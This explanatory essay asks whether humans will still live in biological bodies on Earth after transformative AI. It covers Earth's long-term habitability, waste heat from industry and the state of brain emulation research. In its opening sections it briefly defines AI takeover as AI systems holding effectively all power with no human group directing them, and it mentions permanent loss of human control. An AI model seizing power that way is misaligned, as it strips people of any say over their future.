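# Will humans still live in physical bodies on Earth in the far future after transformative AI?

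## What exactly is being asked, and what are the possible answers?

The question is whether people will go on living as they do now, in biological bodies on a single planet. For nearly all of history nothing else was possible. Advanced AI could change that. Machines able to do the work of human scientists might develop spacecraft that can settle other worlds, medicine that rebuilds the body, and computers that can run a human mind, or they might kill everyone.

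Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) proposed roughly this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and deliberately kept it loose. Superintelligence is a narrower term for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Karnofsky pointed out that an AI that could only read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might still transform the world while falling well short of superintelligence.

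Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that independent mathematicians checked the 17 million lines of proof by computer. Business Today's *Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, concluded that models can now automate AI research and could greatly speed up biology. Nobody yet knows whether the ability carries over from mathematics to the laboratory. If it does, technologies that looked centuries away at the pace of human researchers may be much closer.

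### Bodies and places

The topic contains two separate questions: what humans are made of and where they live. A family in a Mars habitat has ordinary bodies but no longer lives on Earth, while a mind running in a data centre in the Sahara is still on Earth but has no biological body.

An embodied human is a person living in a biological human body, including a body that medicine has kept young or altered. The main alternative is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's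 diary, which can write in the person's style. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model will most likely invent one, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it isn't there.

An upload is a mind that began in a human brain and now runs as a whole brain emulation. (Whether it is the same person as the original is disputed.) A digital mind is any computer system with subjective experience, including uploads and any AI that has experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, used the same broad definition.

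Combining body with place gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | What humans consist of | Where they live | Do humans still live in bodies on Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied on Earth | Living tissue | Earth | Yes |
| Embodied elsewhere | Living tissue | Other planets, moons, space habitats | No, if everyone has left |
| Uploaded | Software | Wherever there is power and hardware, Earth included | No |
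| Extinct | – | – | No |
| Mixtures | Some tissue, some software | Earth, space or both | Depends on who has Earth, and on how one counts |

Mixtures deserve more attention than they usually get. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* divides the future into two options, a universe of biological humans and not much else or a universe full of "something very weird", but then proposes a mixture in which Earth or the Solar System is walled off for humans while the rest of the universe goes some other way. Plans like this, which keep Earth, and perhaps the Solar System, for embodied humans and other Earth life, are called Earth reserves.

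*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) defends a version of the plan and traces it to science fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while bodiless minds run on hardware around the Solar System. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), advanced AIs occupy Earth and the inner Solar System, and humans end up further out. Both futures contain humans and superior machine minds, but only Egan's has people in bodies on Earth.

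Body and place constrain each other. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth now could reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies. A spacecraft crossing between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, and Ord judges such journeys particularly difficult for "flesh-and-blood humans". Software travels more easily, and an essay in The Conversation about the next million years mentions travel by radio as one reason some people might want to upload their minds.

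A civilisation could build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. It could use the power to sustain bodies or to run digital minds on computers. That choice affects carrying capacity, the largest population that a given stock of energy and materials can support, because a digital mind would probably need much less of both than a body does.

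In the table, "extinct" means that humanity has died out without a successor. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes this from a species turning into something else. If everyone uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist as a biological species, but the uploads might reasonably say that humanity had continued in another form.

AI takeover has no row because it leaves open what happens to human bodies. In a takeover, AI systems that no human group directs hold effectively all power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates biological extinction from permanent loss of human control, because people could survive without any real influence over their collective future.

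### Borderline cases

Bostrom calculates that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, and someone 400 years into such a life would plainly still be an embodied human. Inherited changes are harder to classify, because after enough generations of redesign, the descendants might have living bodies that nobody today would recognise as human. The essay in The Conversation predicts this, with the most enhanced lineages becoming new species and a group of holdouts declaring themselves the "real humans". There is no sharp line between human and non-human descendants, and evolution would blur the boundary even without redesign. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is already roughly 300,000 years old.

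Brains joined to machines fall along a scale. A person with a brain implant is still embodied. A living brain in a tank, with a virtual world for its senses, has tissue but no body, so it narrowly fails the definition. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with electronic parts one at a time. No single operation would turn an embodied human into something else, but after the last one no living brain would remain. Baum and Owe call mergers of this sort blurry and set them aside. Asking whether the person would still die without oxygen, nutrients and a narrow range of temperatures is more helpful than applying a definition. If they would, most of what makes Earth valuable to human bodies still matters to them.

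Bostrom notes that an uploaded mind could live in virtual reality or "inhabit a robotic body." An uploaded person with a robot body on Earth would count as a yes if "physical bodies" were read literally. Here she counts as an upload, not an embodied human, because her body isn't biological. Brain researchers, including Zanichelli and colleagues, use "embodiment" more broadly, for connecting a model brain to any body, simulated or robotic. The stricter reading is more useful here because a robot body doesn't need a biosphere and could keep working after Earth had lost its air.

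### Some humans, most humans or most minds

Suppose that in some future year 10 billion embodied people live on Earth and 1 trillion uploads run on computers around the Sun. Humans would still live in bodies on Earth, and there would be more of them than in 2026. Most humans would live this way only if uploads don't count as human. Either way, embodied people would make up just under 1 percent of the 1.01 trillion minds.

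A forecast that most future minds will be digital doesn't imply that people will give up their bodies, because that 1 percent could include almost everyone who started out with a body. Bostrom points out that copying an upload might take minutes or hours, with computing power as the limit. If 10,000 volunteers uploaded and each ended up with 100 million copies, that would make the whole trillion, while 10 billion people stayed in their bodies. Starting from one original, making 100 million copies would take about 27 doublings, or a little over a day at one doubling per hour with enough hardware.

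The 1 percent figure also depends on how we count. Bostrom says uploads might think thousands or millions of times faster than brains do. At a thousand times the speed, the embodied people in the example would have only about 0.001 percent of all experienced time. If the emulations had no experiences, they would not be minds, and the embodied share would be 100 percent. The share also depends on how small a mind can be and still count. Caviola and Saad asked their experts to consider only digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's, and a lower threshold could include many more.

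The answer could also be yes in a bad future. If civilisation collapsed and left 10,000 farmers and no working computers, the answer would be yes whether the question was about some humans, most humans or most minds.

These versions of the question differ most in what a yes would require. For some humans to remain, it may be enough that a group wants to stay, can support itself, and has powerful neighbours who leave it alone. The essay in The Conversation compares such a group to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. Most minds would remain embodied only if nobody within reach ever created digital minds in large numbers, a far stronger condition that would need enforcement everywhere. In line with this, the essay predicts that in the year one million there will be trillions of artificial minds and some humans who look more or less like us,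 fewer than today, on a planet that has largely gone back to wilderness.

### A century, 10,000 years and a billion years

"The far future" can mean very different lengths of time. Over a century, the main uncertainties are whether transformative AI arrives and whether people survive it. Even if uploading worked by 2060, billions of people would have to choose it or be forced into it within about a lifetime for it to empty Earth of humans with physical bodies.

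Farming began about ten thousand years ago. Karnofsky counts two epochal transitions since then, the agricultural and the industrial, the second within the last 300 years or so. Over a period that long, the difficulty of a technology is a weak reason to doubt that it will be developed. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that something is feasible or only that it will come soon. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He says explicitly that obtaining a capability is not the same as using it.

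For a billion years from now, the answer depends largely on physics, because the Sun is slowly brightening. The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. In Bostrom's example, it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five.

A small annual risk also matters more over longer horizons. If embodied life on Earth had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, it would have about a 99 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and effectively no chance of lasting a billion. For even odds of reaching a billion years, the annual risk would have to average about 1 in 1.4 billion. Bostrom describes reasons to think that extinction risk could fall steeply once civilisation has survived the creation of superintelligence and spread to several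 solar systems. But spreading out does much less to protect the people who stay on Earth than to protect humanity as a whole.

### Two classifications of the long run

Bostrom sorts long-run futures into four families, mostly by level of technology, so we have to work out what each family implies about whether humans will still live in physical bodies on Earth.

Extinction, in the sense of dying out, leaves no embodied humans anywhere. Under recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and embodied humans remain on Earth in rising and falling numbers. Bostrom doubts that this cycle could last, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. Also, if there is a lasting chance of leaving the cycle, either by advancing beyond it or by dying out, humanity will eventually leave it.

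Plateau means that technology levels off near today's level or somewhat above it. People would still have physical bodies, and most if not all would live on Earth. Bostrom thinks this unlikely too. He sees no physical law that would stop development at such a level, and a decision to stop would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years and beyond. He allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might achieve this.

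Bostrom uses "posthumanity" for any condition that passes at least one of several thresholds, among them a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and near-complete control over sensory input for most people. People could meet this definition and still have physical bodies. Eight billion embodied people who never left Earth would qualify if they lived to 600. The example with 10 billion embodied people and a trillion uploads qualifies on population alone. So Bostrom's case that the human condition will not last, which I find no reason to dispute at the level of a whole civilisation, is compatible with a large embodied minority on Earth.

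*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and co-authors, classifies the possible futures differently, and the interview *Baum on the Long-Term Future of Human Civilisation* goes through its categories. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is, with embodied people living on Earth. A catastrophe trajectory leaves either embodied survivors, who may or may not rebuild, or nobody. Technological transformation could lead to uploads, thousand-year lives on Earth, or both. On an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands into the Solar System and beyond, and there might be billions of people left on Earth or none.

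The last two types roughly separate a change of body from a change of place. Bostrom's posthumanity can include both, and a single civilisation could go through both. Neither type guarantees that anyone stays human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that analyses of long-term trajectories may count a civilisation as continuing when human descendants or other successors carry it on. A trajectory can therefore look like a great success even if no embodied humans are left on Earth or anywhere else.

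## How long can Earth support human bodies?

If nobody intervenes, Earth will probably stay fit for human bodies for about a billion years, more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Engineers have sketched remedies for most of the natural limits. Heat from industry could become a problem much sooner, within a few centuries at ordinary rates of growth and within about a decade at the fastest rates that self-copying machines might allow.

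### Natural disasters

An asteroid, a supervolcano or a disease could kill everyone long before the Sun does. There are no past human extinctions to count, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the risk from how long humans have survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would have been roughly one in a million, which all but rules out a risk that high. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and using the same one-in-ten chance for that period gives a bound of 1 in 870,000.

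Survivorship bias could make extinction risk look too low, since only a species that lasted long enough to develop science could do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that a long history is still evidence of low risk. If the risk were high, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so unusually fast, so their histories would be short. In their simplest model, the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This is only modest support, because making art is far from having the science to date fossils. Other human-like species typically lasted 600,000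 to 1 million years, which is also consistent with the bounds.

At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years but only a 32 percent chance of lasting a million. The real odds may be much better, because 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound on the risk, and people can now address some of the causes (a spacecraft has already deflected an asteroid). The bound doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which our ancestors never faced.

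### Heat, hunger and thin air

The Sun is brightening because its core contracts as it fuses hydrogen, and a denser core fuses faster. According to the formula used in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026), the Sun will be about 9 percent brighter in a billion years and 20 percent brighter in 2 billion.

Earth's carbon cycle partly regulates its temperature. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, the rain weathers silicate rock, and the carbon ends up in limestone on the seafloor until volcanoes return it to the air. Warmth generally speeds up the weathering, so a brighter Sun would tend to draw carbon dioxide out of the air, cooling the planet but depriving plants of the carbon they need to grow.

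If weathering responds strongly to warmth, the temperature stays near today's and carbon dioxide falls to about 135 parts per million in 500 million years. Most plants, including wheat and rice, are conventionally thought to need at least 150. Maize and sugar cane can survive on about 10, a level that Haqq-Misra and Wolf expect in 1.35 billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) argues from recent data that weathering may respond only weakly to warmth. In that case land plants would last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and die of heat instead. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) provisionally supports this longer estimate after adding weathering of the seafloor and random changes in volcanic activity.

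Heat might endanger people well before the last plants die. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model, Earth is 12 degrees Celsius warmer than now after 900 million years if carbon dioxide stays at today's level. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite an estimate that this much warming could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. Survivors could move towards the poles, where the same model shows conditions improving for complex life.

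Oxygen may run out at about the same time. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times, starting each run 600 million years ago and varying the assumptions. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended up like the present Earth and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen fell below 1 percent of its present level 1.08 billion years from now, give or take 0.14 billion. As carbon dioxide falls and temperatures rise, photosynthesis makes less oxygen, while gases and minerals from Earth's interior keep consuming it. When they repeated the runs with a Sun that never brightened, the decline disappeared.

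The air must become unbreathable for humans somewhat earlier. In the model, oxygen falls to 10 percent of today's level after 1.05 billion years. Even that level is far less than climbers get on top of Everest, where the air has about a third of the oxygen at sea level. However, Haqq-Misra and Wolf found that simple climate models, including the type behind the oxygen estimate, tend to exaggerate warming. Correcting this might postpone the loss of oxygen. Longer-lived land plants wouldn't necessarily help much, though, because the average date hardly changed when Ozaki and Reinhard removed land plants from their model.

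In about 5 billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and begin swelling into a red giant. Schröder and Smith calculated in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (2008) that it would swallow Earth. As the Sun loses mass, its gravity weakens and Earth drifts outwards, but in their calculation the tides that Earth raises on the Sun drag Earth back in. Using newer estimates of those tides, Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin conclude in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases* (2026) that Earth will probably escape. They call the outcome uncertain because nobody knows how fast the Sun will shed mass late in life. Two estimates for a similar star differ by a factor of about 80. This matters little to human bodies, since an unprotected Earth will have been sterile for billions of years by then.

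### Shading Earth, moving it or shrinking the Sun

The easiest remedy is to block some sunlight. In Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, the astronomer Avi Loeb suggests starting with reflective particles in the stratosphere. A sunshade in space would have to block about 8 percent of sunlight a billion years from now and 17 percent after 2 billion. The natural place for it is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where it would keep pace with Earth's orbit. Sunlight pushes on a shade, so a very light one would drift away. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, describes a design that prevents this by tethering the shade to a counterweight nearer the Sun, which cuts total mass about a hundredfold.

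The oxygen decline disappeared under a constant Sun, so a shade that cancelled the Sun's brightening should prevent both the heat and the loss of oxygen. The shade wouldn't keep Earth's interior hot, though. Harry expects plate tectonics, which helps recycle carbon, to stop in about 1.45 billion years, and proposes replacing the lost heat by sinking 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year into the planet. He also imagines a shade that completely hides the red giant while fusion plants on Jupiter beam artificial sunlight to Earth. If that shade failed, everything on the surface would die within hours.

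Another option is to move Earth. *Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) proposes steering an icy body or asteroid about 100 kilometres across so that it passes just in front of Earth. Its gravity would pull Earth forward and widen Earth's orbit slightly. The object would then swing past Jupiter, recover the energy it lost, and return about 6,000 years later. After a million passes, Earth would be 1.5 times as far from the Sun as it is now, far enough to receive the same amount of sunlight as today from a Sun 2.2 times as bright.

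Jupiter supplies most of the energy, but steering the object would still take about 10^23 joules per pass, roughly what the world would use in 150 years at today's rate. Korycansky and colleagues call such planetary engineering "almost alarmingly feasible", but they expect Earth to lose the Moon unless extra passes move it too. One mistake could also send the object into Earth and kill everything larger than bacteria. Harry proposes replacing the object with a stream of oxygen from Jupiter, 120,000 tonnes a second for 100 million years, which would do little harm if it hit the atmosphere.

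The most ambitious plan is to remove mass from the Sun, which lowers the pressure in its core and slows fusion. Mirrors could heat part of its surface until gas escapes. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) calculates that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's hydrogen-burning life. Even the paper's less energy-intensive version needs about 0.03 percent of the Sun's output, some 6 billion times humanity's present energy use. Whether anyone should do this is also disputed.

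Harry simulated a mass removal rate two and a half times as high and got only 0.4 billion extra years of hydrogen burning. The results probably differ because Scoggins and Kipping estimated the Sun's future from models of ordinary lighter stars, whereas a Sun that had lost mass would keep a core already rich in helium. They acknowledge this shortcut, and Harry's approach seems more realistic here. But how long Earth stays in the habitable zone matters more for people living on it, and even in Harry's simulation that time rises from 1.7 billion to 9.2 billion years because the Sun brightens more slowly.

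All of these projects are speculative, and a civilisation would have to maintain some of them for longer than animals have existed. But it would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. A warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a small rise in temperature makes it radiate a good deal more heat.

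Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe that is a quarter as much, and Earth reflects 30 percent of it, leaving 238 watts per square metre, or P = 1.2 × 10^17 watts in total. If industry adds Q watts from nuclear or fossil fuels, Earth warms until it radiates P + Q. With a present average temperature T of 288 kelvin (15 degrees Celsius), the warming is

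ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/P)^(1/4) − 1].

If Q is 1 percent of P, the formula gives 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7 degrees of warming. It leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in warmer air, so the real figure is probably higher. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with published climate simulations of industrial regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

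The world now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, enough to warm Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree. One percent of absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, 60 times as much. If energy use grew 2 percent a year, the average of the industrial era, it would reach that level in about 207 years (ln 60 / ln 1.02). If it doubled every year, it would take about six years. No economy has grown that fast, but Harry assumes a one-year doubling time for machines that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves. Transformative AI could make such machines possible on Earth too.

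The table applies the formula to the danger levels that Balbi and Lingam use.

| Warming | Possible effect | Heat as share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | Modest warming, on top of the greenhouse effect | 1% | 60 | 210 | 6 |
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity, if warming is fast | 9% | 520 | 320 | 9 |
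| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for placental mammals | 18% | 1,100 | 350 | 10 |
| 42 °C | Oceans start escaping to space | 72% | 4,400 | 420 | 12 |

Heat equal to 9 percent of absorbed sunlight adds as much energy as a billion years of solar brightening. If the heat doubled every year, it would go from barely troubling to enough to cause the loss of the oceans in about six years. These timelines assume that growth continues and that Earth warms as soon as the heat is released. The oceans would delay the warming, and the delay would matter little over centuries but a lot in the fastest case.

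For Earth to stay livable, heavy industry has to stop growing, move off the planet or be paired with enough cooling to offset its heat. Could better technology avoid that choice?

Greater efficiency would only delay each date. Cutting waste heat tenfold would add about 116 years at 2 percent growth, or just over three years with yearly doubling.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat because they use energy that would have reached Earth anyway. They warm the planet only by being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they collect. But the sunlight reaching Earth is limited, and covering the entire planet with black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees. Solar power beamed down from space would avoid that limit, but all of it would add heat.

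A sunshade could offset industrial heat by blocking an equal amount of sunlight. This would work well if the heat equaled 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and perhaps at 10 percent. At 100 percent, which is about 6,000 times present energy use, the shade would have to keep Earth in darkness. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than 13 years. Moving Earth is far too slow to help. Very hot radiators above the atmosphere could shed heat from a smaller area, but moving the heat up to them would be so hard that it would probably be easier to put the factories there.

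The remaining options are to cap energy use or move industry into space, where its radiators can spread over a much larger area. Heat from space industry would not build up on Earth, though a Dyson swarm could still cause trouble by shading the planet.

A cap wouldn't have to make people poor. If 10 billion people shared the 1 percent allowance, each would have 120 kilowatts, nearly 50 times today's average. The greater danger is industry that serves purposes other than human needs, such as running enormous numbers of digital minds. Computers and factories can work in temperatures that would kill a person, so owners who didn't care about people could keep expanding long after Earth had become too hot for human bodies.

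## Can a human mind be moved into a computer, and would the person survive?

A mind running on a computer would not need oxygen, crops or a mild climate, so most of the limits on how long Earth can support human bodies would not apply to it. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Emulating a human looks achievable over centuries, and possibly within decades. Even better neuroscience may never settle whether the person would survive the move.

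Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the first detailed plan for emulating a brain on a computer, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in 2008. They argued that engineers could do this without understanding how the brain thinks, as long as they copied its parts and the interactions between them accurately enough. Their estimates of the computing power required ranged from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second, depending on how much detail was needed, which was an open question. At the time, the worm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete connectome, or wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times as fast as they could then. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

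To make an upload, researchers would have to preserve a brain, scan it, trace its wiring, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the model, and check it against the original. The table shows how far they have got with the two main kinds of data, wiring and activity.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Living neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, about ten maps | About half |
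| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, nerve cord included | Complete in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

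### Preserving the brain

To see individual synapses, researchers usually cut a brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. Neuroscientists first stabilise the tissue with aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde that fix it almost instantly, but they had no way to keep a fixed brain intact for a century. Cryonics companies, which store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain indefinitely, but their antifreeze drew water out of it and crushed its fine structure. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, developed in 2015, combines the two methods. Once aldehydes have fixed the brain, antifreeze can enter slowly enough to avoid most of the shrinkage, and the brain then cools into a glass without forming ice.

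*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, from Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, describes how the method won the foundation's prize. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth watched a rabbit and a pig being preserved over three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he wasn't watching them, and imaged randomly chosen pieces himself. He and a second neuroscientist judged the brains traceable, meaning an expert could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

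The 2015 method has to start before death, which the law doesn't allow for people. Nectome's newer version has to start within about twelve minutes after death. The company reports that a pig brain appears traceable after surgery lasting four and a half minutes. Work on its best human brain, from a man who died of the nerve disease ALS, began about 90 minutes after his death, and Hayworth doesn't think that brain is traceable. Nectome therefore plans to work only with people who choose a medically assisted death.

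A brain that can't be traced today may still hold the information, because tracing depends on present-day microscopes and software. But ordinary deaths damage the brain far more than the deaths Nectome plans for. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a cryonics patient whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, then lay cold for three hours before preservation started. After four years in storage, samples still had recognisable synapses but had shrunk severely.

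Fixation kills every cell, so a fixed brain can be read, but no known technique can revive it. Cooling living tissue without fixing it might one day let people wait for better medicine and wake up in their own bodies. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region central to memory, to a glassy state at −196 °C and stored some of them for a week. After rewarming, the synapses worked and could still strengthen after intense stimulation, a process that neuroscientists link to learning. The response grew by 38 percent on average, compared with 58 percent in untreated slices, but the comparison included only 15 slices, so the difference could be chance. The slices were also only a third of a millimetre thick, and testing slices can't show whether the mouse would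 have remembered anything.

### Would the memories still be there?

Long-term memory doesn't seem to need continuous brain activity. In some operations surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Memories must therefore be stored in some lasting physical structure, but neuroscientists disagree about which one.

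Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, with molecular details playing a smaller part. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that a brain perfectly preserved by the aldehyde method would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median for an emulation that reproduced the original animal's memory-based behaviour was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive.

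Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, with the median in between, so few respondents may have believed the odds were close to even. Specialists in the physical basis of memory gave a median of 30 percent and other neuroscientists 50 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others replied to the invitation, and one author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. But the invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to take part.

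### Scanning and tracing

Nearly all brain maps that show individual synapses are made from electron microscope images. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and then people correct its mistakes. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest finished map by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and was published in September 2026. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Even with AI doing most of the tracing, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

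The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample of the same size, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Storage is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and that images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much. Better compression could greatly reduce both figures.

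The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, writes that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a whole mouse connectome to take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human checking another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough. He cites a polymer that swells tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can image it; protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours; and Google's PATHFINDER software, which can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a single stream of work would take about 850 years to check a mouse brain, so the plan relies on running many streams at once.

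Schons's figure works out to about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a human brain has over twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse's. Governments have paid for projects of that size, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

### Inferring how each cell and synapse behaves

Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, and forty years later no model reproduces everything the worm does. A connectome is a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect, but it mostly leaves out how strongly a signal passes between them, how fast it fades, which chemicals carry it and how the connection changes with use. Researchers still lack many of these details for the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues also found no worm model that included neuropeptides, small molecules that can alter how whole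 circuits respond.

One way to fill these gaps is to record living neurons. Imaging with dyes and proteins that light up when neurons are active can cover a large part of a small brain, but it is usually too slow to catch individual electrical pulses. Electrodes catch the pulses but sample at most a few thousand cells. The best compromise so far is a recording of 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, taken about 200 times a second in a single zebrafish with its head held still. No experiment on any animal has recorded more than 90 percent of its neurons at once, even at slower speeds. This may be physically impossible in mammals, because their brains are large and opaque and instruments damage the tissue they enter.

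The other way is to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure. If the size, shape and molecules of a synapse reliably predict what it does, researchers could learn the rules in small animals and apply them to a human brain whose activity nobody had recorded. Electron microscopes reveal few of those molecules, but methods that swell the tissue can label many more. Januszewski and Jain describe a new dataset that records both activity and wiring in the same young zebrafish, which should allow a direct test of whether structure predicts behaviour.

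Much of the case for uploading people after death depends on whether such rules exist. The jump from 40 to 62 percent in the survey suggests that many neuroscientists expect structure alone to leave something out. A living volunteer could at least have parts of her brain recorded first.

The body may matter too, because a brain emulation would have to supply realistic versions of the signals the body normally sends to the brain, including hormones. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a 2026 map of how a fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map challenges the idea that behaviour is centrally controlled.

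### Running the model and checking it

A virtual fruit fly attracted wide attention in March 2026. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected an existing model of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on its antennae, and then eats.

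The brain model is partly responsible for this behavior, because stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons activates the neurons that make a fly feed. But software that engineers trained to imitate real flies controls the leg movements, and the brain model steers that software through only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that normally carry commands to the body. The engineers set the strength of many of these links by hand. The simulated fly's vision hardly affects its behavior, and the model largely leaves out hunger, hormones and learning. Eon Systems acknowledges these limitations. A much cruder brain model could probably have produced similar-looking walking.

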